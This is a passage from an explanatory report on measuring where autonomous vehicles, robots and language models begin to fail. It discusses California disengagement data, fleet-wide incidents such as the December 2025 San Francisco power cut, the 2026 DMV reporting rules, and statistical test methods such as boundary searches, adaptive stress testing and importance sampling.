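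More miles per disengagement also doesn't mean that one company's cars drive better than another's. Zoox's true figure for 2025 was probably at least 39,000 miles per disengagement, about twice Waymo's, even allowing for chance in a count of only 20 disengagements. But the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

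A statewide average is also of little use, because the companies behind it change. Test cars in California drove about 9 million miles in 2023, including 3.3 million without a driver, and Cruise accounted for 63% of the driverless miles, according to Insurance Journal (2024). After Cruise stopped operating, the total fell to 4.5 million in 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). It rose above 9 million again in 2025, without Cruise.

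People have kept using the reports because there was little else. Claims Journal (2020) described them as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, though the companies questioned their value. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, still found reliability data on AI systems scarce and used the California records among their main examples.

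### Statistical models and studies of causes

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fitted a model to two years of events, from December 2017 to November 2019. The expected rate of disengagements for car $i$ on day $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\, x_i(t)$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the company's rate per 1,000 miles at that date. If $\lambda_0$ falls over time, the cars need less help per mile. Companies reported miles only by month, so the researchers spread each month's total evenly over its days.

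| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Average per 1,000 miles | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 0.083 | From about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 0.120 | From about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 0.225 | From about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 0.593 | Constant at about 0.6 |

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is the least certain result, because all its events in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. The other trends are more believable, but they show change over time. The model has no term for traffic, speed or type of road, so 1,000 miles on a quiet suburban road count the same as 1,000 miles in a city centre. Hong and colleagues point out that the data don't include the test environment, such as whether the car was on a busy street or a freeway.

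They also checked whether some cars in a fleet had more events per mile than others, and found almost no sign of it. The check was weak, since Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two events each and Cruise's about half an event. Still, one would expect similar rates from cars that run the same software, and for the same reason they probably share the same weaknesses.

One study of the written descriptions, which Song and colleagues summarise, attributed 35% of disengagements to planning, 26% to hardware or software faults, 21% to perception and 7% to vehicle control. The state sets no categories for causes, so researchers define their own for each study.

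Ward used a computer to sort the 2023 reports into groups with similar wording. The 6,584 disengagements had only 312 different descriptions, because companies reuse standard phrases. More than half of the events fell into one group, and 1,926 of those involved a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Each description appears 21 times on average, so the most frequent cause may only reflect the standard wording of the company that reported the most events. Wrong predictions may still be common, since the crowd robots described earlier had the same trouble. Ward also mentions researchers who tried to recreate the situations in simulation and found that many descriptions had too little detail.

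The state's reports give the type of road for every disengagement but not for the miles in between, so they can't show whether cars disengage more often per mile on streets or on freeways. In 2017, for example, six of Waymo's 63 disengagements happened on highways, according to The Robot Report (2018). That is a higher rate per mile than on streets if Waymo drove less than about 10% of its miles on highways, and a lower rate if it drove more. One older study in Ward's summary found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, which would suggest that density does little harm, but the reports can't support that as a claim about failures per mile.

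### Why the rates can hide a cliff

To find a cliff, a tester needs the number of failures and miles driven at each level of difficulty. The California data combine all levels, and companies choose how many miles to drive at each. In the hypothetical example below, a company's overall failure rate improves by more than half even though its cars fail more often on hard streets.

| | Easy miles | Events on easy streets | Hard miles | Events on hard streets | Overall rate per 1,000 miles |
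|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Year 2 | 180,000 | 18 | 20,000 | 30 | 0.24 |

The rate stays at 0.1 per 1,000 miles on easy streets but rises from 1 to 1.5 on hard streets. The average still falls because the company did half of its driving on hard streets in the first year and only a tenth in the second. The company may not have intended to mislead anyone, since opening a service in a new suburb would have the same effect.

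In human driving, an average can hide even a large rise in the crash rate on a small, difficult share of the miles. Waymo (2026) calculated that only 1.5% of human driving in its main cities takes place between midnight and 4 a.m., when fatal crash rates are 2 to 6 times as high. If the night rate were 5 times the day rate and then doubled, the overall average would rise by only about 7%.

Companies also have good reasons to keep their cars away from the limits of what the cars can handle. A driverless system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) explains that Cruise's cars would stay inside a fixed area and that the software would route them only along streets within their capabilities. This is sensible, but if a car begins to fail at 40 pedestrians per junction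 and the company keeps it away from junctions with more than 30, the public record will show a flat performance curve with no sign of the cliff.

Test drivers also make the limit hard to see, because they intervene before the car has clearly failed and nobody learns whether it would have coped. If they become more nervous in heavy traffic, disengagements will rise with density even if the car drives just as well. In the studies that Song and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 1% of disengagements led to a crash. The rest are a mixture of averted crashes and false alarms, and the proportions probably differ between quiet and crowded roads.

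### Cruise's comparison of two cities

In October 2017, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, compared what the company's cars encountered in San Francisco and in suburban Phoenix. Published measures of how much denser one test site is than another are rare. The figures for lane changes and passing come from Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*, and those for emergency vehicles come from General Motors.

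| Per 1,000 miles | San Francisco | Suburban Phoenix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 772 | 143 | 5 |
| Passing another vehicle in the opposing lane | 422 | 17 | 25 |
| Emergency vehicles met | 270 | 6 | 45 |

Vogt wrote that challenging situations were "up to 46 times" more common in San Francisco, according to DeBord's *GM is testing its autonomous cars in one of the most challenging cities*. That figure is probably the unrounded ratio for emergency vehicles, so it is the most extreme item on the list.

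General Motors also reported that its cars in San Francisco predicted 32 times as many possible interactions between objects. If each interaction involves two objects, about 5.7 times as many objects would be enough to produce this increase, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects.

These are counts of encounters, so a high count doesn't mean that the cars failed more. Vogt argued that software developed in the suburbs "requires a complete tear-up" to succeed in a dense city, which implies a performance cliff between the two. But Cruise had an interest in presenting its own test site as the one that mattered, and it published no failure rates by city to support this argument. According to a Verge article reproduced on techyes, the General Motors report left out how often drivers had to take control.

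Even with failure rates for each city, a large difference in failures per mile would not be enough to show a cliff. Suppose that in any city, a car fails once in every 1,000 attempts to pass a vehicle in the opposing lane. It will fail 0.42 times per 1,000 miles in San Francisco and 0.017 times in Phoenix. The rate is about 25 times higher in San Francisco only because the car attempts more passes per mile there. A sudden rise in failures per attempt as streets get more crowded would be evidence of a cliff. To detect one, companies would have to record successful attempts as well as failures, and how crowded the street was each time.

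### The rules that replaced the reports

California ended disengagement reporting with new regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The DMV said it dropped the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports it published in February 2026 are therefore probably the last complete set.

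What a company has to report now depends on its permit, as the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out.

| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| System failures | Yes | No | Only cars whose user must be ready to take over |
| Immobilised vehicles | No | Yes | Driverless cars |

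Monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly ones were due by the end of September. Since July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

A system failure is a malfunction or decline that prevents the system from driving reliably and leads the test driver to take over. Precautionary takeovers no longer count. The industry asked for this change so that companies would not have to report routine events. It should make the figures easier to compare, but it also removes some early warnings. A driver who takes over because the car is passing cyclists more and more closely has noticed a shrinking safety margin, even if nothing has malfunctioned yet.

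Hard braking could fill part of that gap because measuring it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. As the DMV described the proposal in February 2026, an event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. Only events on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more count. Many crowded city streets have lower limits, so the measure leaves out much of the driving where density is highest.

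The DMV can also impose narrower restrictions than before. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, it may limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate. These controls suit a system with a known cliff. Limiting fleet size matters because some failures appear only when many cars need something at the same time.

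### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco at its peak. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some for long periods, and added to the congestion.

Waymo published its account a few days later. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm its choice before moving. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. Waymo then paused its service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

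The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could handle a dark junction. The shared help described earlier ran out because requests came in faster than the remote staff could answer them. Suppose a support team can answer 300 requests an hour and normally gets 150. If a power cut raises this to 600 an hour for two hours, 600 unanswered requests pile up. Clearing them takes four hours after demand returns to normal, unless the company takes cars off the road.

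Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Such a precaution can make a small fleet safer but immobilise a large one.

The company said it would send its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also planned to improve its emergency procedures and expand its training for firefighters and police. If the cars send fewer requests to the support team, it should take a larger power cut to overload the team. But the team would be no bigger, so a different event that leaves many cars needing help at once, such as a flash flood, could still overload it.

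### Other failures that many cars share

Cars in a fleet share software, wireless networks and remote staff. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed poor wireless connections caused by a music festival on the other side of the city. As in the power cut, something outside the cars had changed, but the streets were no harder to drive on. A road test on an ordinary day would not have revealed the weakness, but disconnecting several cars at once might have.

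Software faults can follow a different pattern, in which the same mistake recurs on different days. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December to update the software across its fleet, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, opened an investigation. School buses stop every school day, so the cars were failing in a specific but routine situation, and every car with that software was likely to share the weakness.

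A company can also stop a whole fleet because of one event. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and the company then halted operations across the country, according to Insurance Journal. The other cars had not broken down, but when every car runs the same software, a serious failure in one raises doubts about the rest. The service can therefore go from normal operation to none in a few weeks.

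Stopping is often a safe way for a single car to fail, but a stopped car can still be hit. Among 168 crashes in California that Song and colleagues studied, the driverless car was standing still in 41%, and the most typical sequence was a collision after it had stopped. When dozens of cars stop in the same district, they can also block ambulances and fire engines. Whether a fleet degrades gracefully therefore depends on what each car does, how many stop together, and where.

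An average rate does not show this. If a fleet of 1,000 cars has one stoppage an hour on average, day and night, and the stoppages are independent, ten or more will happen in the same hour about once in a thousand years. If 500 of the same 8,760 stoppages in a year instead happen in one hour during a power cut, the yearly rate is unchanged, but a support team sized for that rate would be overwhelmed.

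The new reports on immobilised vehicles could reveal such clusters, because operators of commercial fleets must give the time and place of each stoppage. If stoppages are independent and equally likely at all hours, the variance of the hourly count should be about equal to its average. In the imaginary fleet with the power cut, the variance would be about 29 times the average. Rush hours would also raise the variance, so an analyst should compare the same hour on different days.

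## Raising difficulty until the system breaks

Road records rarely show how hard each street was to drive, but in a simulator or on a test site, the tester sets the difficulty. The most direct way to find a cliff there is to raise one difficulty variable step by step until the system fails.

### Planning the test

1. Choose the difficulty variables from the intended use. For a warehouse robot, they might be the number of obstacles, the width of the gaps and the number of people walking about.
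2. Build a generator that changes one variable and holds the others fixed.
3. Run repeated trials at each level, including levels beyond the intended use.
4. Fit several curves to the results and compare them.
5. Report the critical point and the width of the fall, each with an interval.

Changing one variable at a time is hard because the variables are often linked. Adding obstacles to a room, for example, also narrows the gaps between them, so a tester who wants to isolate the effect of the number of obstacles has to use smaller ones. The layouts at each level should also differ, because 30 runs in one room measure performance only in that room. For their graph puzzles, Rameshkumar and colleagues rejected any graph that might be a copy of an earlier one with the points renumbered.

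The number of runs needed at each level depends on how small a drop the tester wants to detect. To tell a success rate $p_1$ from a success rate $p_2$, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs at each of the two levels. The 7.84 comes from the usual error rates, a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real one. For 90% and 60%, the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.33 / 0.09$, or about 29 runs. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 196.

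Some levels need fewer runs. If the first ten runs at a level all fail, the tester can stop, because a system with a 60% success rate would fail all ten only about once in 10,000 times. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested a more general method, which chooses each new run based on how uncertain the results are so far. On benchmarks for agents, the method needed 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly. It reduced the number of runs only slightly on a benchmark where nearly all prompts produced the same behaviour.

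### Fitting the curves

Suppose a tester runs a robot 30 times at each of six levels. Three curves are worth comparing:

- A logistic curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{(x-c)/w})$, is an S shape centred on the critical point $c$.
- A geometric curve, $p = r^x$, describes a constant risk per obstacle.
- A step has one success rate up to some level and another beyond it.

The table shows the imaginary results and the number of successes that each fitted curve predicts.

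| Obstacles | Successes in 30 runs | Logistic | Geometric | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 29.9 | 24.8 | 28.7 |
| 20 | 29 | 29.5 | 20.5 | 28.7 |
| 30 | 27 | 26.5 | 16.9 | 28.7 |
| 40 | 14 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 3 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 5.7 |

The logistic curve is clearly the best of the three by the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The score is 95 for the logistic curve, 126 for the step and 170 for the geometric curve. The logistic curve's critical point is 39 obstacles, with a 95% interval of about 37 to 42. Success falls from 90% to 10% over $4.39w$, which is about 20 obstacles, with an interval of roughly 16 to 29. If the number of obstacles in the warehouse changes by 20 in a normal day, this drop is a cliff for its operator.

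If all 30 runs had succeeded at 30 obstacles and none at 40, the best-fitting width would be zero, only because the tester tried no level in between. The tester should then scan more finely between 30 and 40 obstacles, using the same approach by which Song and Cai located a break near 14 items. Fitting a logistic curve also assumes near-perfect success at easy levels. If the robot fails 5% of all runs because of a loose cable, the tester should cap the curve at 95%, or the fit will make the drop look wider than it is.

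### Finding the drop by halving

With many levels, testing all of them is wasteful. Suppose there are 64 levels, and the robot succeeds up to level 41 and fails from level 42. The tester counts a level as passed if at least 24 of 30 runs succeed, and starts in the middle:

| Level tested | Result | Drop must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Pass | 32 and 64 |
| 48 | Fail | 32 and 48 |
| 40 | Pass | 40 and 48 |
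| 44 | Fail | 40 and 44 |
| 42 | Fail | 40 and 42 |
| 41 | Pass | 41 and 42 |

Testing six levels takes 180 runs, compared with 1,920 for all 64. This assumes the robot fails at level 64, which would take another 30 runs to check.

Halving the difficulty range always ends at two neighbouring levels, one above the pass mark and one below, even if the slope is gentle and the two success rates barely differ. It therefore shows where success crosses the mark, but not how steeply it falls. To measure the width of the drop, the tester has to add levels on both sides and fit a curve.

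Halving can also miss a drop if success rises again. If the robot fails at levels 10 to 20, recovers, and fails again from level 42, the table above stays the same, because the search never tests a level below 32. Language models recovered in this way on the menu puzzles described earlier, once most of the puzzles had no solution. If success falls twice, from 100% to 70% and later to zero, a search with a pass mark of 80% finds only the first drop, and one with a pass mark of 50% finds only the second.

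Noise is a smaller problem if the drop is large. With a pass mark of 24 out of 30, a level with a true success rate of 90% fails about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% passes about 2% of the time. But a wrong result at the first level tested permanently sends the search into the wrong half. It is safer to test every eighth level first and then repeatedly halve the stretch where success drops. This takes 11 levels and 330 runs, and misses only dips that fit between the levels tested in the first pass.

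### Several variables at once

A grid of every combination soon becomes too large to test. Six variables with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, or about 470,000 runs at 30 per combination. With 18 variables, even two levels each give 262,144 combinations.

Level-set estimation avoids most of these runs by looking only for the line, or surface, where success crosses a chosen rate. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates success everywhere from the runs so far, on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. For each setting it gives a best estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, which is larger far from any run. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, describe a rule from 2005, the "straddle", for choosing the next run. It picks the setting with the highest value of

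$$-|\mu - \gamma| + 1.96\,\sigma$$

where $\gamma$ is the chosen threshold. The estimates are on a scale where 0 means 50% success, 1 means 84% and 2 means 98%. With a threshold of 50%, three possible settings might compare as follows.

| Setting | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 obstacles, wide gaps | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.41 |
| 30 obstacles, wide gaps | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 20 obstacles, narrow gaps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

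The next run tests the narrow gaps. The model predicts success there, but its estimate is so uncertain that the true success rate could easily be below 50%.

The straddle worked well in simulations with two variables, but with eight it did no better than a quasi-random design, which spreads the runs evenly. Letham and colleagues explain that single pass-or-fail results are very noisy near the threshold, which leads rules of this type to keep choosing settings at the edges of the range, where uncertainty is highest. Rules that estimated how much a run would reduce uncertainty across the whole space did better. Their tests used mathematical functions and a model of one person's eyesight, so the ranking may differ for robots. A tester with many variables should at least compare any rule for choosing runs with evenly spread runs.

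### Underwater vehicles at Johns Hopkins

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, describes a boundary search that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed for uncrewed underwater vehicles. A "performance boundary" is a region where a small change in the scenario switches the vehicle from one type of outcome to another, such as from returning home to hitting an obstacle. The search runs a batch of random scenarios, then gives each possible new scenario a priority of

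$$V^a \times d^b$$

where $V$ measures how much the outcomes of the most similar past runs vary, $d$ is the average distance to those runs, and $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two. New runs therefore go where results disagree and runs are sparse. The software finally lists pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes, so that engineers can see what made the difference.

On artificial functions with known boundaries, the search needed about half as many runs as an evenly spread design: 500 instead of 1,100 with two variables, and 12,100 instead of 26,200 with three. Adding the third variable multiplied the number of runs by about 24 for both methods. Variables that had no effect also interfered with the search. Mullins largely fixed this by estimating the effect of each variable and shrinking the range of those with little effect.

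The largest test was a simulated mission with 18 variables, including the starting time, the positions of obstacles and the time window for sending data. Each method produced at least 850,000 valid runs. The search found pairs across each boundary that were only 4% to 8% closer together than those from evenly spread runs, but it found at least 50% more examples on the rarer boundaries. In one pair, a shorter time window made the vehicle leave a blocked route earlier, which saved enough fuel to finish the mission, but the vehicle later crossed a forbidden area on the way home. Mullins's team deliberately gave the vehicle poor decision rules so that every outcome would occur, so the number of failures is not evidence about real vehicles.

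Random failures make this kind of search less efficient. When outcomes were uncertain only near a boundary, the search still worked well unless the uncertain zone was very wide. When failures could happen anywhere, its accuracy dropped steeply as the rate of these failures rose from zero to 10%, because every stray failure looks like a boundary. It still did better than evenly spread runs. The formula also gives no priority to places where all the neighbouring runs succeeded, so the search can miss a small pocket of failures unless an early run lands in it.

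In November 2017, the team tried five of the simulated pairs on a real vehicle in the water. Two pairs behaved as predicted. In another, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as expected but then took a different route. In the remaining two, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the testers changed the fuel level or the time window. The boundaries had shifted because the tides and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulation. A critical point from a simulator therefore needs a few real runs on either side before anyone uses it as an operating limit.

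### Roads at the edge of a car's ability

Most test generators for driving software keep producing scenarios until the car fails and discard those in which it succeeds, according to *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). DeepJanus, a tool presented in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), keeps both. It looks for pairs of similar roads, one that the car can drive and one that it can't.

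DeepJanus starts with a road the car can drive, copies it, and bends one copy slightly. Each road's score is half the lane's width minus how far the car strays from the centre. In a 4-metre lane, a car that strays 1.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that strays 2.3 metres scores −0.3. If the two scores have opposite signs, the pair lies on the frontier between success and failure. The tool repeats this over many generations, favouring pairs whose roads are similar to each other but different from the pairs it has already found.

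Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a lane-keeping system in a simulator, one trained on a single wavy road and the other on a much more varied set. They then checked whether the failing road in each pair met US design guidelines, which require curves with a radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. For the poorly trained system, 56 of 229 failing roads met the guidelines, compared with only 1 of 142 for the well-trained system. That road exceeded the minimum radius by less than half a foot.

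Every system has a frontier, but these two differed in whether theirs included roads that the car might really meet. Knowing this is often more useful than knowing whether performance falls steeply, which this method doesn't measure. The car may drift gradually further from the centre as curves tighten, but the method counts this as a failure only once the car crosses the line.

The result was less reassuring for software that reads handwritten digits. People correctly read 69 of 90 digits that a version with 99.1% accuracy got wrong at the frontier. They were less sure of these digits than of those from a weaker version, but the frontier was clearly still within what people can read, despite the software's high average accuracy.

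A company can also use such a search to set a car's operating limits. In *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Yu and colleagues propose a search that helps identify the operational design domain without access to the car's control software.

### Boundary search for language models

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, applied the idea to language models, though not to agents that act over many steps. They search for prompts that a model passes about half the time by adding demands to a simple request. In one category, the demands are writing constraints, such as a length limit. In another, a user tries to argue the model out of a correct answer, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

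With 823 requests and 83 constraints, there are about 76 million ways to combine one request with three constraints, before removing constraints that conflict. The search rewards a prompt by

$$1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 0.5|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that pass. If a prompt is too easy, the search shifts towards adding more demands, and if it is too hard, towards fewer. It also returns more often to requests and demands that have worked before.

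To check the results, the researchers ran the prompts on nine models and placed models and prompts on a shared scale of ability and difficulty. If the search had worked, the pass rate predicted from this scale would be near 50% for each prompt on its intended model. The average predictions ranged from 35% to 56% for writing constraints and from 39% to 54% for sycophancy. Predictions for individual prompts were typically off by 16 to 29 percentage points. The method finds a model's boundary fairly well on average, but a single prompt is weak evidence of where that boundary is.

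Running time would be a bigger obstacle for agents. Wang and colleagues used 40 attempts per prompt and aimed for 50 boundary prompts per model. For an agent that takes half an hour per task, the same numbers would mean 2,000 runs and 1,000 hours, not counting the tasks that turned out too easy or too hard.

### Factors that nobody thought to vary

The main objection to all these methods is that testers vary only the factors they thought of. A robot that passes every test with 60 obstacles may still fail on a shiny floor if no test included one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search can only combine requests and demands they collected in advance. A more efficient search doesn't solve this problem, because it still explores the same list of variables.

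Testing combinations of factors is a partial answer. Fei and colleagues found that changing two things at once hurt a robot arm more than the separate effects predicted, so a list of ordinary factors can still produce surprises. A tester can cover every pair without running every combination. With three yes-or-no factors, four scenarios are enough:

| Scenario | Dim light | Shiny floor | Heavy load |
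|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Four scenarios can cover every yes/no combination of any two factors among dim light, a shiny floor and a heavy load. The saving grows quickly with more factors. Eight scenarios can cover every pair among 18 yes/no factors, while testing every full combination would take 262,144. But the four scenarios can miss a failure that needs all three conditions at once, and no design of this type tests a factor that is missing from the list.

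Logs of real use can help identify factors missing from a test and show how far to raise the difficulty. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the complexity of real graphs and proofs as well as generating their own. In one of their examples, a question about asteroids would take 177 steps to answer from a large database, and a test that stopped at 20 steps would leave such questions out. When they had models check real mathematical proofs, accuracy again dropped sharply as the proofs got longer, so the pattern was not limited to their artificial puzzles.

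Logs can also show that the tests left out a variable. Suppose the tests predict 95% success with 25 obstacles, but a supervised warehouse trial at that level records 8 failures in 40 runs. The tests predicted about 2 failures, and 8 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 500 such trials. Something other than the number of obstacles is making the warehouse harder, and the engineers can look for it by comparing the failed runs with the successful ones.

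Logs can help find a cliff only in conditions that the system has already met. A cautious operator keeps a robot out of the busiest aisles, just as companies keep driverless cars off streets the cars can't handle. The logs will therefore have the fewest runs where a cliff is most likely.

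## Searching for failures and estimating how rare they are

Random testing, like a sweep through levels of difficulty, can miss a failure that needs several conditions at once. Suppose a delivery robot always falls on a wet ramp in low sun, and one trip in 10,000 includes both. A tester who runs 1,000 random trips has a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each run, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 1,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

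Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the same reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as people. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no higher than this, at 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

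A fleet of 100 autonomous cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, even if no one died. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

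Waymo had driven 150 million driverless miles in California by June 2026, more than half of the 275 million. But a software update can introduce new failures, so miles driven with old versions are weaker evidence about the current one.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million can still occur thousands of times a day. If the probability is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples will almost always contain no examples of the behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that such a test can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

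Testers have three main ways to learn more from each run.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, and a model of how likely each event is | A likely example of failure |
| Importance sampling or splitting | The natural frequency of the test conditions, and a way to produce more failures | The probability of failure |
| Forecasting from extremes | A score for how close each trial came to failure | The worst case to expect in many more trials |

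None of them directly locates a boundary, as a sweep does. They can show the tester where to start one.

### Rewarding a search for likely failures

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the surroundings and tries to make the system fail:

1. The tester builds a simulator with a probability for each event, such as a pedestrian changing direction.
2. At each moment, the search program picks the events, and the system responds as it normally would.
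3. The program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of each event's probability, so unlikely events cost it more. It also gets a bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty that grows with the distance by which the run missed one.
4. Over many runs, the program learns which events earn the most, and it returns the best run it has found.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program favours the most likely route to a failure. A crash that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 100 has a penalty of 4.6 points. A crash that needs three events, each with a probability of 1 in 20, has a penalty of 9.0 points and is 80 times less likely.

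In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters involving two aircraft and in 25 of 100 involving three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

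The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search was designed to cause failures and the aircraft started in positions likely to lead to one. In a set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later prototype had near-collisions at a rate of about 1.7 in 10,000. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so its results don't prove that the system was safe in them.

The search found some three-aircraft encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the system instructed them all to hold the same rate of climb. The developers already knew about this flaw, which suggests that it was a real weakness and not just a quirk of the simulator.

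Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search algorithm when it found near-collisions that happened under only one of them. Among 2,700 starting positions, 10 led to near-collisions only under ACAS X and 22 only under TCAS. A developer could use the same comparison to find situations that a new version handles worse than the old one, even if the new version is safer on average.

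A search can also return failures from which testers learn little about the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simple simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian was to blame for the collision in two of the three scenarios. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored people until they had stepped into the road. A tester could follow up on that failure by systematically varying how far from the road the pedestrian starts, to see whether collisions begin suddenly or gradually.

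Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and the same types of failure repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

Newer tools for language models try to avoid this repetition by looking for patterns. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one wrong answer, from a failure mode, which is a group of wrong answers with a common cause. It uses earlier results to choose each test, either trying a new topic or exploring near a known failure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) applies the idea to agents, such as those that edit code or use websites, and groups their failures by cause. A description of a recurring fault is more useful to a developer than a hundred examples of it, but the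 developer can't tell from either how often the fault will occur in use.

### Making rare conditions common

Importance sampling estimates that frequency. The tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{natural probability of the conditions}}{\text{their probability in the test}}$$

Suppose a robot encounters fog on one trip in 1,000. It fails on 20% of foggy trips and never on clear ones, so its true failure rate is 0.02%. The table compares two tests of 1,000 trips each.

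| | Natural conditions | Fog on half of the trips |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy trips | 1 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 0.2 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.002 |
| Estimated failure rate | Usually zero | About 0.02% |

Under natural conditions, the tester would need about 555,000 trips for an equally precise estimate. The foggy test also shows that the robot fails on a fifth of foggy trips, a sharp drop in performance that can't be seen in the overall rate.

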